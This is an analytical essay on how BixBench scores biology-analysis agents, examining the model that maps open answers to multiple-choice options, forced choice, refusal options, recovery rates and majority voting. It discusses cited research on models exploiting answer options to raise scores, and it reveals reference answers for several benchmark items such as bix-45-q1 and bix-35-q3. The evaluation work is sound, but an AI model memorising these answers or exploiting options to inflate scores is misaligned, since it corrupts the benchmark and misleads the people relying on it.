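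A numeric answer can fall halfway between two options. The answer 5.80% is 0.3 points from both 5.5 and 6.1, so even a mapping model that always picks the nearest option has to break a tie. Here both options were wrong, so the choice didn't affect the score. If either had been the reference answer, an arbitrary choice would have determined whether the answer was marked correct.

The mapping model also passed over options that were clearly nearer to the agent's answer. The answer 6.8% is 1.3 percentage points from 8.1% and 2 from 4.8%, and 436 is much closer to 397 than to 512. The nearer option was correct in both cases, so the agent lost two points it would have earned if the mapping model had picked the nearest number. On the five questions in capsule bix-13, the mapping model's choices earned one point, while picking the nearest number every time would have earned three.

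In forced choice, the mapping model has to pick an option even when the agent's answer fits none of them. The agent answered "Cannot be determined from the data" to bix-60-q1, bix-1-q1, bix-1-q2 and bix-25-q4, and the mapping model picked a wrong number each time. Random picks would have been right once in four on average.

The agent fared better on bix-10-q3, which asks in which group of health workers COVID-19 severity differed significantly between those who received the BCG vaccine and those who received a placebo. The agent replied that no group showed a significant difference, which contradicts all four options. Even so, the mapping model chose "1–50 patients", and the answer was marked correct.

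The identifier in bix-58-q1 is a name made of digits, so an answer is either right or wrong. The mapping model chose 1018517, the option numerically closest to the agent's 1038775, although that distance has no biological meaning.

Answers in words can have the same problem. In bix-43-q5, which asks for the main cellular mechanism, the agent named a pathway in which the gene TP53 regulates cell death. Only one option mentioned TP53, in connection with the cell cycle. The mapping model picked that option in forced choice, and the option was correct.

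An agent may hedge by writing "35%, or 58% if I exclude genes with low counts" when both numbers are options. The mapping model has to pick one, and if it tends to pick the first, the score depends on which number the agent wrote first. The question may show which number is right by specifying which genes to exclude, but an answer-only mapping model isn't given the question. To handle hedging, Myrzakhan and colleagues wrote a judge prompt that allows extra information only if it doesn't conflict with the correct answer.

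In a related case, bix-61-q1, the agent reported 4,416 discarded pairs of DNA reads for one sample and 402 for the other. The options ranged from 341,095 to 352,495. The second model, forced to choose, picked the lowest option, although it was more than 70 times either count.

Question bix-53-q4 asks how many pathways meet a condition, but all four options are tiny fractions that look like p-values. The agent answered with a count, "1". The option closest to 1 was the largest fraction, which was also the reference answer, so the agent got credit.

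In bix-54-q5, the agent gave a ratio of 6.35 to 1 between two strains, while the options give the first strain's share of the total. Converting the ratio gives

6.35 / (6.35 + 1) = 0.864

which lies in the range 0.80–0.89, a distractor. The mapping model chose 0.90–0.99 and the agent got the point. If the mapping model treated 6.35 as a plain number, the highest range would indeed have been the closest, but the published record doesn't include its reasoning.

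A mapping model may also solve the question itself. Suppose the question is 1,224 divided by 9, the options include 136, and the agent writes "the calculation did not finish". A mapping model that sees the question can do the division and return 136. The score then partly reflects the mapping model's ability, and it would rise if the developers switched to a better mapping model.

A mapping model that sees the agent's notebook can work out the answer itself, even when the question is too hard to answer from memory. For example, if the notebook lists the treeness of five trees but the agent never averages them, the mapping model can. This is reasonable if the score is meant to rate the evidence in the notebook, but misleading if it is meant to rate the agent's conclusion.

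Leaving out the question and the notebook makes this failure less likely, because the mapping model has little information, but it also makes mismatched formats harder to resolve. If the mapping model receives only "1" and four fractions, nothing in its input shows that the agent was counting pathways.

### A "no match" output

In forced choice, the mapping model must pick an option even when an answer is blank, evasive or far from every option on the list. Such an answer gives no reason to prefer any option, so the choice is a guess, but it is scored the same way as a real match.

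Developers can avoid this by allowing one more output, such as "none" or "invalid". The prompt of Wei and colleagues has such an output and consists of four parts:

- Task: select the choice that is closest in meaning to a given statement, which is the tested model's open answer.
- Criteria: the choice may expand on the statement, summarise it or match it exactly. For numbers, prefer the smallest "reasonable" difference. It is acceptable to choose none "if no option closely aligns with the statement".
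- Output: a capital letter or "None", with a short explanation, in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily.
- Inputs: the list of choices and the statement.

If an agent answers "42.5%" and the options are 12%, 35%, 58% and 81%, the mapping model could justify returning either 35%, because it is the nearest number, or "None", because 35% isn't close. This prompt doesn't define a reasonable difference, so two mapping models, or two runs of one model, may return different outputs. A numerical limit, such as the 1% that Chandak and colleagues allowed in their grading, would remove much of this uncertainty.

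Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a shorter mapping prompt in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. They asked language models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and gave them eight phrases to choose from. Most replies were in the required format. When one wasn't, they gave GPT-4o the original prompt, the reply and the options, and told it to return the option that the other model had selected or "INVALID ANSWER". Asking for the other model's selection reduces the risk that GPT-4o answers the question itself, but some risk remains because GPT-4o still sees the full question.

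Developers also have to decide how to count a "no match". Murthy and colleagues calculated their results from the valid replies only, which suits a study of preferences. In a test of ability, the same rule would reward vague answers. For example, 50 of 100 answers might match the correct option, 20 match distractors and 30 match no option. Accuracy would then be 50% if the 30 count as wrong and 71% if they are left out.

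A "no match" output means that the agent's answer matches none of the listed options, whereas a refusal option such as "insufficient information" is itself an answer that the agent could believe is correct. When BixBench offers the refusal option but no separate "no match", the mapping model uses the refusal option in both cases.

The mapping model doesn't consistently match numerical answers to the nearest option. In capsule bix-49 of Weidener and colleagues' results, the agent gave 1,764 for a number of genes, and the model chose "insufficient information" even though 1,766 was an option. It did the same when the agent answered 3.87 and 3.83 was an option. In the same capsule, however, it matched a p-value of 8.7E-25 to the option 7.04E-26, which is about 12 times smaller. Both 3.83 and 7.04E-26 were correct, so the agent got credit for the p-value but not for 3.87, which was much closer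 to the correct answer.

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave language models arithmetic problems with two options, both wrong, such as 1 and 4 for the sum 0 + 0, and told them to respond only with A or B. GPT-4o never pointed out that both options were wrong or gave the correct answer anyway, although it solved every problem when one of the options was correct.

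The researchers then added a warning that the correct answer might not be on the list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 0.1% to 99%, while GPT-4o reached only 0.9%. In another test, they replaced the numbers with unrelated nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked a noun every time, whereas Llama 3.1-405B and Qwen2-Math-7B always refused.

These 2024 models were answering questions themselves, and current models may handle both tasks better. But the results show why developers should test their chosen mapping model instead of relying on the prompt's wording. Góral and colleagues also found that models objected much more often when they could write out their reasoning first, so developers could have the mapping model give its explanation before the letter.

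### Checking the mapping model

The easiest check is to replace every agent answer with an empty string. A mapping model that can return "no match" should do so every time. One that must pick an option has to guess, so with four options it should be right on about 51 of BixBench's 205 questions. A score above about 64 would be hard to explain by luck and would mean that the mapping model can find correct options without the agent's help.

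This is possible even if the mapping model sees only the options. One BixBench question, bix-45-q1, asks for a p-value and offers 9.8765e-23, 3.1415e-9, 7.6968e-54 and 1.2345e-12. The correct answer is 7.6968e-54. The other three look invented because they begin with descending digits, the digits of pi and ascending digits, respectively.

For the notebook-based variant, the developers can delete the open answer and give the mapping model only the notebook. Any accuracy above what the model gets with empty inputs then comes from what it finds in the notebook. If accuracy is almost as high as when the answer is included, the agent's conclusion has little effect on the score.

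Shuffling the answers is a harder test than deleting them. Each question gets the agent's answer to another question, preferably one of the same type, so that a question asking for a percentage still gets a percentage. The mapping model then gets text that looks like a normal answer but is unrelated to the question. Accuracy should fall to about the level for empty inputs, and the rate of "no match" should rise sharply. If it doesn't, the mapping model matches answers to options too readily.

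To check whether the position of the options affects the choice, the developers run the same answer several times with the options in a different order. A reliable mapping model picks the same option each time, whatever its letter. Wei and colleagues ran this test on models that answered questions directly, giving credit only if a model was right in every rotation of the list. LLaMA-2-70B's average accuracy over 11 benchmarks fell from 75.2% to 58.4%. Some of this decline comes from lucky guesses, which are rarely right in every rotation. Matching a given answer to a list should be easier than answering the question, so a mapping model ought to be more stable. Position is most likely to matter when there is a tie, such as an answer of 5.80% that falls midway between the options 5.5 and 6.1.

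For numerical answers, a program can also choose an option, as a check on the mapping model. It extracts the number, converts units where necessary and finds the nearest option. Cases where the program and the model disagree are worth reading, such as the two in bix-13. The program can also match no option if the nearest one is further away than a set limit. Artificial Analysis does something similar in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of data analysis with open answers, where a numerical check can override the judge model.

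For answers in words, a second mapping model from another developer can help, mainly by showing where the two models disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because if neither model can output "no match", both may map an answer of 42.5% to the 35% option when no other option is closer.

The most direct way to check the second model's mapping is to have people read a sample of answers with their options and pick the matching option or "no match", without knowing which option is correct. For BixBench, the most informative answers are those the judge model rejected, because mapping can turn them into correct ones. Weidener and colleagues' agent had 105 of these, few enough for people to label them all.

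Wei and colleagues compared GPT-4's assessments with human assessments of 500 answers from six benchmarks and found 80% agreement, with a sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. They considered this high enough to use GPT-4 for mapping. But one disagreement in five is a lot for a method meant to measure differences of 10 or 15 points between formats. Some disagreements may not affect the score, for example if the person and GPT-4 picked different distractors. Others may cancel out, as the gains and losses did in the BixBench examples, but this isn't guaranteed.

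Judging a free-text answer against the correct option looks more reliable. Myrzakhan and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4's verdicts and found an error rate below 5% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. The two studies used different questions, models and measures, so the comparison is rough. Still, deciding whether an answer agrees with one option is plausibly easier than choosing among four, especially when none of them fits.

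BixBench's mapping step appears to have no published error rate, with or without the notebook. The 80% from Wei and colleagues is a poor substitute because their questions mostly test general knowledge and everyday reasoning, while many BixBench answers are numbers that fall between the options. Weidener and colleagues don't name their mapping model or print its prompt, so outsiders can't repeat the mapping exactly, but they can label the published answers by hand and compare those labels with the recorded choices.

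## What the answer options add to the score

Weidener and colleagues' agent had 132 correct answers under forced choice, compared with the 100 open answers the judge model had accepted, although the agent did no further work between the two gradings. Options can add points through lucky guesses, elimination, near misses matched to the closest option, credit for open answers that were graded too strictly, and clues in the options themselves.

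### How options turn a wrong answer into a right one

If one of k options is correct, a random pick is right with probability 1/k. The chance level is 50% with two options, 25% with four, 20% with five and 10% with ten. Guessing only helps on questions the model can't solve, so a model that solves 95% of the questions and guesses the rest would score 96.0% with five options and 95.5% with eleven.

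*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) tested models on 300 grade-school maths problems with five and with eleven answer options. GPT-4o's accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the two formats, but the accuracy of Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, differed by more than 20 points in one setting. Guessing can't account for all of Gemma's gap, because chance accuracy differs by only 11 points between the formats.

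Ruling out wrong options improves the odds of a guess. A model that can rule out two of four options, for instance because they give percentages above 100 for a share of a total, is right half the time if it picks at random from the other two.

Answer options can turn a near miss into a correct answer, because the closest option may be the correct one. In the example of the two bacterial strains, the options are 12%, 35%, 58% and 81%, and 35% is correct. If the mapping model always picks the nearest number, any answer between 23.5% and 46.5% is marked correct. That range is more than 30 times as wide as the one a judge model with a 1% tolerance would accept.

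The distractors determine this range, which can extend much further on one side of the correct answer when that answer is the smallest or largest option. BixBench question bix-43-q3 asks for a number of genes and offers 677 (correct), 955, 1,761 and 2,757. Any count from 0 to 815 is closest to 677. The agent in Weidener and colleagues' study answered 525, which is 22% too low, and got the point in forced choice.

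Answer options can also reverse an overly strict grade, for example when a judge model marks "5.22%" wrong because the reference answer is 5%, but the mapping model assigns it to the 5% option.

Finally, the correct option may stand out from the distractors in length, precision or subject. A model can then pick it without working out the answer, and in some cases without reading the question.

In BixBench, the agent can't use the answer options because it never sees them. The model that maps the agent's answer to an option can still guess, pick the nearest option or reverse a strict grade. It could also eliminate options or follow clues in them, but its task is to match the agent's answer to an option, so it has a reason to do so only when none matches.

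### What a model gains by reasoning over the options

The gains can be much larger when the model under test sees the options before it answers. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 language models on 15 benchmarks and varied whether and when the options appeared. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they gave open answers.

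Guessing explains only part of this. To correct for it, Raman and colleagues calculated what each model would have scored if it had guessed at random on every question it got wrong in free text. With four options, this is

corrected score = 0.75 × free-text score + 0.25

Nearly every model still did better when it could see the options. Picking the option closest to a computed answer accounted for about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only with the options, so it was not the main explanation either.

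Much of the rest probably comes from using the options to solve the question. A model can substitute each one into an equation to see which fits, or start again when its result isn't on the list. Chandak and colleagues found that all the models they examined typically tried to solve a multiple-choice question without the options first, then tried again or assessed the options one by one if their answer wasn't listed. This made their responses longer than their responses to the same questions without options.

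Raman and colleagues also replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". In a quarter of the four-option questions, the replaced option was correct, so a model could no longer find the answer by comparing the options. Most models' scores fell by 2 to 15 points, even though they had reasoned about the question before seeing the options.

Grading may explain some of the 30 to 40 point gap. Raman and colleagues graded free-text answers with a program that rounded the correct answer to as many digits as the model had reported and then required a match. A model that gave an extra digit and got it wrong lost the point in free text, but could still pick the right option in multiple choice.

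The paper concludes that multiple choice remained a good proxy for free-text performance as long as the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. This supports BixBench's design, which goes further by having a separate model choose the option. The 30 to 40 points therefore can't be used to estimate how much the options add to BixBench scores.

### Clues in the options

Chandak and colleagues measured how much information the options alone contain by training Qwen3-4B to predict the correct option without the question. If a benchmark had its own training set, they used that. Otherwise, they trained on half of the test set and measured accuracy on the other half.

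The last column of the table adjusts for the chance level:

adjusted score = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

It is 0 for random picks and 1 for perfect accuracy. It can also be read as the share of questions whose answers the options reveal, if the model guesses at random on the others.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance level | Accuracy without the question | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
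| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |

The 83% on TruthfulQA v2 is less impressive than it looks next to the 41% on MMLU-Pro, because random guessing would get half of the TruthfulQA answers right. TruthfulQA's creators cut the options from four to two after other researchers found that picking the odd one out often gave the right answer. The trained model still scored well above 50%, so it had found some difference between true and false options.

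Adding distractors didn't remove the clues that make it possible to answer without seeing the question. MMLU-Pro expands MMLU's four answer options to ten, using distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. The chance level fell from 25% to 10%, yet accuracy without the question rose from 39% to 41%. Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by language models make the problem worse. That concern applies to BixBench, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted its options.

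Like the distractors in bix-45-q1, those in another BixBench question, bix-35-q3, look invented. They are 2.3456, 0.9876 and 1.2345, while the correct answer is 1.8921. Other questions have better distractors. In capsule bix-37, which concerns the protein ENO1, none of the distractors looks invented, and some are correct answers to other questions about the same data. An agent that reports a fold change instead of its logarithm will find its wrong answer among the options.

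Chandak and colleagues point out that a model able to find the answer from the options alone might not do so when it also has the question. Qwen3-4B reached 41% on MMLU-Pro when they trained it for the task, but 23% when they only prompted it. The experiment therefore measures how far the correct options differ from the distractors, but doesn't show how much of any model's ordinary score comes from that difference.

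Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that choosing the right answer without seeing the question isn't always a flaw. They gave 12 language models only the options from three benchmarks. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. They then read 180 written explanations from three of the models. Some followed shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, discarded false statements, looked for what the options had in common, or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct an ARC question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

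In one ARC question, about demonstrating a reaction that releases heat, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine without seeing the question, because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model picked the glass bottle.

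Their defence of such strategies doesn't apply to a mapping model. A test may reasonably credit a model for its skill at reconstructing a question from the options, but in BixBench the agent would get credit for the mapping model's skill.

How often this happens in BixBench is unknown, but its options contain fewer clues than ARC's. Four decimals with no other text reveal little about the question. A mapping model may also ignore an obvious clue. The options for question bix-28-q3 are −38.789, −30.4551, −15.6789 and −22.1234, and two of the wrong ones end in four consecutive digits (6789 and 1234). After the agent had answered incorrectly, Weidener and colleagues' mapping model chose one of these, −22.1234, over the correct −30.4551.

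### The accounting formula

Three numbers determine the forced-choice score when the agent's answers are fixed. Let p be the share of open answers that the judge model accepts. Let m be the share of accepted answers that the mapping model assigns to the correct option. Let g, the recovery rate, be the share of rejected answers that the mapping model assigns to the correct option.

Out of N questions, the judge model accepts p·N answers, and p·m·N of them end up at the correct option. It rejects the other (1 − p)·N, and (1 − p)·g·N of those end up there too. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives

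forced-choice accuracy = p·m + (1 − p)·g

The formula involves no assumption about how the mapping model works, because it only divides the correct choices into two groups. If m is 1, so that no accepted answer loses its point, the recovery rate follows from the two published scores:

g = (forced-choice accuracy − p) / (1 − p)

Raman and colleagues' correction for guessing is the special case in which m is 1 and g is 0.25. It roughly fits the models that FutureHouse tested at BixBench's launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17% on open answers, so the formula predicts 38% on forced choice, and Weidener and colleagues list its actual score as 40%. For GPT-4o, which scored 9% on open answers, the formula predicts 32%, and they list 33%.

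The formula also shows why options help weak agents more. With m at 1 and g at 0.25, an agent that gets 20% on open answers gains 20 points from forced choice, while one that gets 80% gains only 5. If two agents have the same m and g, forced choice multiplies the difference between their scores by m − g. With m still at 1, a 10-point lead on open answers becomes 7.5 points when g is 0.25 and 3.5 points when g is 0.65.

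### The same agent work, scored three ways

Two sets of published results include all three BixBench scores for the same agent work. Weidener and colleagues used the 205 questions of version 1.5, while bio-xyz's *bio-benchmark*, a code repository, has results from February 2026 on the revised subset BixBench-Verified-50. Both come from the company Bio.xyz, which employs Weidener and colleagues, so they are not independent tests of the procedure.

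The subset results cover 550 answers, 11 attempts at each of the 50 questions. The recovery rates in the table are calculated assuming that m is 1.

| | Weidener and colleagues, 205 answers | bio-xyz, 550 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Open answers accepted | 100 (48.8%) | 392 (71.3%) |
| Correct with a refusal option | 113 (55.1%) | 468 (85.1%) |
| Correct in forced choice | 132 (64.4%) | 495 (90.0%) |
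| Open answers rejected | 105 | 158 |
| Rejected answers recovered in forced choice | 32 | 103 |
| Recovery rate g | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Recoveries expected from random picks | 26 | 40 |

The chance level is 25% in Weidener and colleagues' study because their item table lists four substantive options for each question. It should be the same for Phylo's subset, since Phylo drew its questions from the same benchmark and revised their wording and reference answers. The refusal option lowers both scores because it lets the mapping model decline to match an answer.

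The assumption that m is 1 holds for Weidener and colleagues' agent, since their item table shows that the mapping model assigned all 100 accepted answers to the correct option. For bio-xyz's run, m is unknown, but a lower m would make the recovery rate, g, even higher. If the mapping model had failed to assign 5% of the accepted answers to the correct option, g would be 0.78 instead of 0.65.

If the mapping model had picked at random for every rejected answer, forced choice would have given 61.6% in Weidener and colleagues' study and 78.5% in bio-xyz's run. The actual scores were 2.8 and 11.5 points higher. In Weidener and colleagues' study of 205 questions, the model recovered 32 of the 105 rejected answers. Random picks would recover at least that many about one time in eight, so the gain from forced choice in that study is compatible with guessing.

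### What lies behind a recovery rate of 0.30

The individual answers in Weidener and colleagues' table give a different picture, because few of the mapping model's choices look random.

Eight of the 105 rejected answers agree with the reference answer after rounding or differ from it by less than half a percent. The agent gave 0.050128 where the reference was 0.05, 3.54% for 3.5%, 0.545791 for 0.55, and 5.22% for 5%. It also gave 268 patients for 267, 101,853 genetic variants for 101,817, and a ratio of 2.67 for 2.68. The eighth answer, a sentence comparing two bacterial strains, had the right conclusion but slightly different counts. The mapping model assigned all eight to the correct option.

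The judge model treated such differences inconsistently. It accepted 57.43% for a reference of 57% and 35.34% for 35%, but rejected 5.22% for 5%. But not all eight rejections were clearly wrong. The number of patients with complete data is an exact count, so 268 is a mistake if the true number is 267.

If the judge model had accepted all eight, the open-answer score would have been 108 out of 205, or 52.7%, and the gain from forced choice would have fallen from 15.6 to 11.7 points. Forced choice would then have recovered 24 of the 97 rejected answers, a rate of 0.25, which is the chance level.

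Even so, the remaining recoveries weren't all guesses. In many of them, the agent's number was wrong but closest to the correct option:

- 161 genes, where the correct option was 166
- 215 samples, where it was the range from 160 to 180
- an increase of 41%, where it was 33–36%
- 64 microRNAs, where it was 49
- a test statistic of 1.65, where it was 0.76–0.78 and the next option began at 3.0

Proximity to a distractor also loses points. At least 13 of the rejected answers matched a distractor or fell inside its range, so mapping them correctly meant choosing the wrong option. For bix-3-q4, the agent counted 191 genes, which fell within the distractor 100–200, while the correct range was 400–500. For bix-16-q1, which asks for a gene, the agent named CCND1, a distractor. In other cases, the agent's number was outside the distractor's range or value but closer to it than to the correct option.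 For bix-30-q1, the agent reported 36% of microRNAs, and the mapping model chose 35%, although the correct option was 28%.

A recovery rate near 0.25 can therefore arise without any guessing, because it averages near misses, which were matched to the correct option, with other errors, which were matched to distractors. The mapping model did choose blindly in a few cases, such as bix-10-q3, where the agent had found no significant group but the model had to name one.

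Weidener and colleagues argue that their agent's higher scores reflect correct analysis "rather than reliance on answer-option priors". As evidence, they cite capsule bix-8, in which their agent got all six questions right, K-Dense Analyst got four, and GPT-5 got none. The agent had answered those six questions correctly without options, so the case supports the open-answer score of 48.8% but has no bearing on the 32 points that only forced choice added.

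### What could produce a recovery rate of 0.65

In bio-xyz's run, the mapping model recovered 103 of 158 rejected answers, compared with about 40 expected from random picks. The agent attempted each question 11 times and probably repeated many of its mistakes, so the 158 answers are not independent. The repository's 95% confidence interval for the open-answer score, 67.4% to 74.9%, treats all 550 answers as independent. If every attempt at a question had the same outcome, there would be only 50 independent results, and the interval would be about 58% to 82%.

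Under the same extreme assumption, the rejected answers would come from about 14 questions, and the mapping model would have chosen the correct option for about 9 of them. Random picks from four options would do at least that well about once in 500 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for the 0.65 even if the errors are highly repetitive.

The score with a refusal option supports the same conclusion. If m is also 1 in that format, the mapping model in bio-xyz's run recovered 76 of the 158 rejected answers (48%) even though it could have chosen "insufficient information", compared with 13 of 105 (12%) in Weidener and colleagues' study. Most of the recoveries in bio-xyz's run were therefore answers that the mapping model matched to an option without being forced to.

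One possible reason is that the open-answer grading was stricter. The repository's description mentions a copy of the original BixBench judge but doesn't show how the judge handled rounding or format. If it often rejected answers such as 5.22% when the expected answer was 5%, many of the 158 were already correct as open answers.

Revising the questions may also have changed the kind of mistakes that remained. Phylo added missing details, such as which regions of a genome to include. An agent that knows these details is less likely to calculate a different quantity. Its remaining errors may be small deviations due to software versions or filtering, which usually leave its answer closest to the correct option.

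Disputed reference answers can have a similar effect, depending on the distractors. Mirror Physics found that its own agent and K-Dense's gave the same "wrong" answers to bix-61-q5 and bix-16-q1. The dispute over bix-61-q5 concerns a supplied file that lists genetic variants as if the sample, a bacterium, had two copies of each chromosome. Weidener and colleagues' agent missed the reference answer by only 0.01, and it was marked correct when it had to choose an option. The dispute over bix-16-q1 concerns the sign of a gene's essentiality score. Reversing the sign leads to a different gene, so an agent can't reach the reference answer by picking the nearest option.

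The mapping model may also have found correct values in the agent's notebook, as the original BixBench procedure allows. bio-xyz's repository uses a copy of the original option-selection code, but its description doesn't show whether the input included the notebook.

Another possible cause is that the program sends all the questions from a capsule in one request, so a single response may contain several answers. If the judge model sometimes missed the answer to the question being graded and the mapping model found it, the judge's reading error would count as a recovery.

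Quite different mixtures of these causes can produce the same recovery rate, and the formula can't separate them. Suppose the judge model rejects 100 answers. In one case, 53 of them are correct, the mapping model recovers all 53, and random guesses recover 12 of the other 47, so most of the gain corrects grading errors. In another, all 100 are real mistakes, but 65 are closest to the correct option and 35 to a distractor, so 65 wrong answers get credit. The recovery rate is 0.65 in both cases.

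Separating them requires, for each question, the agent's answer, the reference answer, the options, the judge model's verdict and the mapping model's choice in both formats. A reviewer who doesn't know what the mapping model chose could then mark which rejected answers were defensible. For the others, a program could calculate which option was nearest. Recoveries where the answer was neither defensible nor nearest to the correct option might come from guesses, clues or help from the notebook. Running the mapping model on empty answers would indicate how much came from the options alone.

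The repository lists a results file for each of its three runs, so such a review may need no new experiment. It could also be short, because the summary shows 22 of the 32 capsules at 100%, and the errors it counts are all in the other ten. The summary doesn't specify the scoring method.

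## What an "insufficient information" option does

Removing the "insufficient information" option raised the score of Weidener and colleagues' agent from 55.1% to 64.4%. The extra 9.3 points came from answers that the mapping model had first assigned to that option and then had to assign to one of the four substantive options. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a declined question from a wrong answer, because both count as zero, but coverage and precision can.

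### Coverage and precision

LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's earlier biology test, also lists "insufficient information" among its options. Inspect's *LAB-Bench*, a version of the test for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, reports three measures. If a model picks an option other than refusal on A of N questions, and C of those picks are correct, then

coverage = A / N

precision = C / A

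accuracy = C / N = coverage × precision

The last line holds only if refusal is never the right answer. Otherwise some correct responses would be refusals, which precision leaves out.

Suppose an agent picks a substantive option on 30 of 100 questions, gets 20 of them right, and declines the other 70. Its coverage is 30%, its precision 67% and its accuracy 20%. Picking at random among the four substantive options on every question would score 25% on average. The agent scores lower because it declined so often, even though the answers it gave were right more often than random guesses would be. If it had guessed on the 70 questions it declined, its expected score would have been 37.5%.

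An agent scores below the guesser when coverage × precision is less than 0.25. An agent with 50% precision does so if it declines more than half of the questions, and one with 80% precision if it declines more than about 69%.

Precision can also be misleading, because an agent that answers one easy question correctly and declines the rest has a precision of 100%. Two agents' precision figures are therefore comparable only if their coverage is similar.

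### How many answers the option absorbs

When the open answers stay fixed and only the refusal option disappears, the gain in accuracy is

gain = share of questions declined × share of those that are right when forced

Many combinations of the two shares could produce the published gain of 9.3 points. If 25% of the forced choices were right, as expected from random picks, the mapping model had declined about 37% of the questions (0.093 / 0.25). If 50% were right, it had declined about 19%.

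The calculation assumes that choosing "insufficient information" never earns a point and that removing the option affects only the questions where it was chosen. For example, an answer that the mapping model had matched to the option "35%" must stay matched to it. This is plausible if a separate model does the matching, but much less so if the tested model sees the options, because a different list may change how it reasons.

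Weidener and colleagues' item table lets us check the estimate. The mapping model chose "insufficient information" for at least 66 of the 205 questions (32%). When it had to choose again without that option, 19 of the 66 choices were correct (29%). Answers it had already matched to a substantive option kept that option. The true figures are therefore much closer to the first estimate than to the second.

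With the refusal option, this agent answered about 68% of the questions (its coverage) and got about 81% of those right (its precision, 113 of 139). In forced choice, coverage is 100% by definition, so precision equals accuracy, which was 64.4%. Forced choice raised the agent's score even though a smaller share of its answers were correct.

### The multiple-choice scores of 2025

Weidener and colleagues list the scores of the two models that FutureHouse tested at BixBench's launch:

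| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| With a refusal option | 21% | 25% |
| Forced choice | 33% | 40% |
| Gain from removing the option | 12 points | 15 points |

Rodriques and colleagues described the scores with the "insufficient information" option as worse than random. This is true of GPT-4o if "random" means guessing among the other four options, which would score 25% on average. By that measure, it is also true of Claude if its score was slightly below 25% before rounding. Both models scored above the 20% expected from guessing among all five options.

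The announcement gives no coverage figures, but they can be roughly estimated from the gains. If forced choices on the declined questions were right 25% of the time, GPT-4o declined 48% of questions and Claude declined 60%, and precision was 40% for GPT-4o and about 63% for Claude. If the forced choices were right half the time, GPT-4o declined 24% and Claude 30%, and precision was 28% and 36%. Under either assumption, both models did better than random picks on the questions they answered, and Claude had lower coverage and higher precision than GPT-4o.

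FutureHouse also tested the models without any analysis, to measure how well they could answer from recall alone. Rodriques and colleagues report that the forced-choice scores were near this baseline. A score of 40% on 296 questions is too far above the 25% expected from guessing to be luck, but general knowledge and clues in the options could account for it. Removing the refusal option therefore raised the scores without showing that the models could analyse the data.

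### Why voting lowered the score

FutureHouse also had each model analyse every capsule ten times and took the most frequent multiple-choice result as its final answer, a technique called majority voting. This often helps because correct answers tend to match, while wrong ones vary. On BixBench it did not improve the score, and with the "insufficient information" option available, the score fell moderately as the number of votes grew. Rodriques and colleagues think this was probably because votes for that option accumulated.

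Voting favours the most common outcome on a question, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the runs on one question end in refusal 50% of the time, in the correct option 30%, and in one of the three distractors 20%. A single run is then right 30% of the time. With random tie-breaking, a vote over three runs is right about 28% of the time, and a vote over ten runs about 23%. With very many runs, the vote is almost never right, because refusal nearly always wins.

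Without the refusal option, the runs that had ended in refusal would be divided among the four substantive options. If they split evenly, the correct option would get 42.5% of the votes and each distractor about 19%, so voting would help. On questions where most runs make the same mistake, voting lowers accuracy in forced choice too. When accuracy is near chance, the two effects can roughly cancel, which would explain why FutureHouse saw no benefit from voting in forced choice either.

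A developer who wants to keep both the option and the vote could first count votes among the substantive options, and decline to answer only if too few runs chose any of them. In the example, the correct option would then usually win. The threshold for declining would also affect the score, so the developer would have to report it.

### Who declines

In LAB-Bench, the tested model reads the options and picks one itself. If it picks "insufficient information", it has in some sense declined to answer, whether from caution, lack of knowledge or a habit from training. In BixBench, the agent never sees that option, so the mapping model makes the choice.

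The meaning of an "insufficient information" answer depends on what the mapping model reads. In the original procedure it reads the agent's notebook, so it may choose that option because the code crashed or the results support none of the other options, even though a better analysis of the same data might have found the answer. The tendency to decline that Rodriques and colleagues saw in the tested models may therefore have arisen partly because the mapping model chose "insufficient information" when the notebook was poor.

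The mapping model used by Weidener and colleagues works only from the agent's open answer. It can pick the refusal option either because the agent wrote that the question couldn't be answered or because the agent's answer fits none of the options. Weidener and colleagues interpret the option in the first way, writing that it tests a distinct capability, recognising when the data and analysis don't support a definite conclusion.

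Their item table mostly points to the second reason. In five of the 66 cases, the recorded answer is "Cannot be determined from the data". Most of the others are definite results:

- For bix-56-q1, the agent counted 32,228 amino acids, while the options ran from 11,245 to 15,623.
- For bix-3-q1, it found 247 genes, and the lowest option was 300 to 500.
- For bix-38-q3, it gave 5.22%. The mapping model chose "insufficient information" even though 5% was an option, and the correct one.

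None of these answers contains any doubt about the evidence. An agent that reported 13,809 amino acids just as confidently would have received credit for bix-56-q1, with no sign of refusal in the record.

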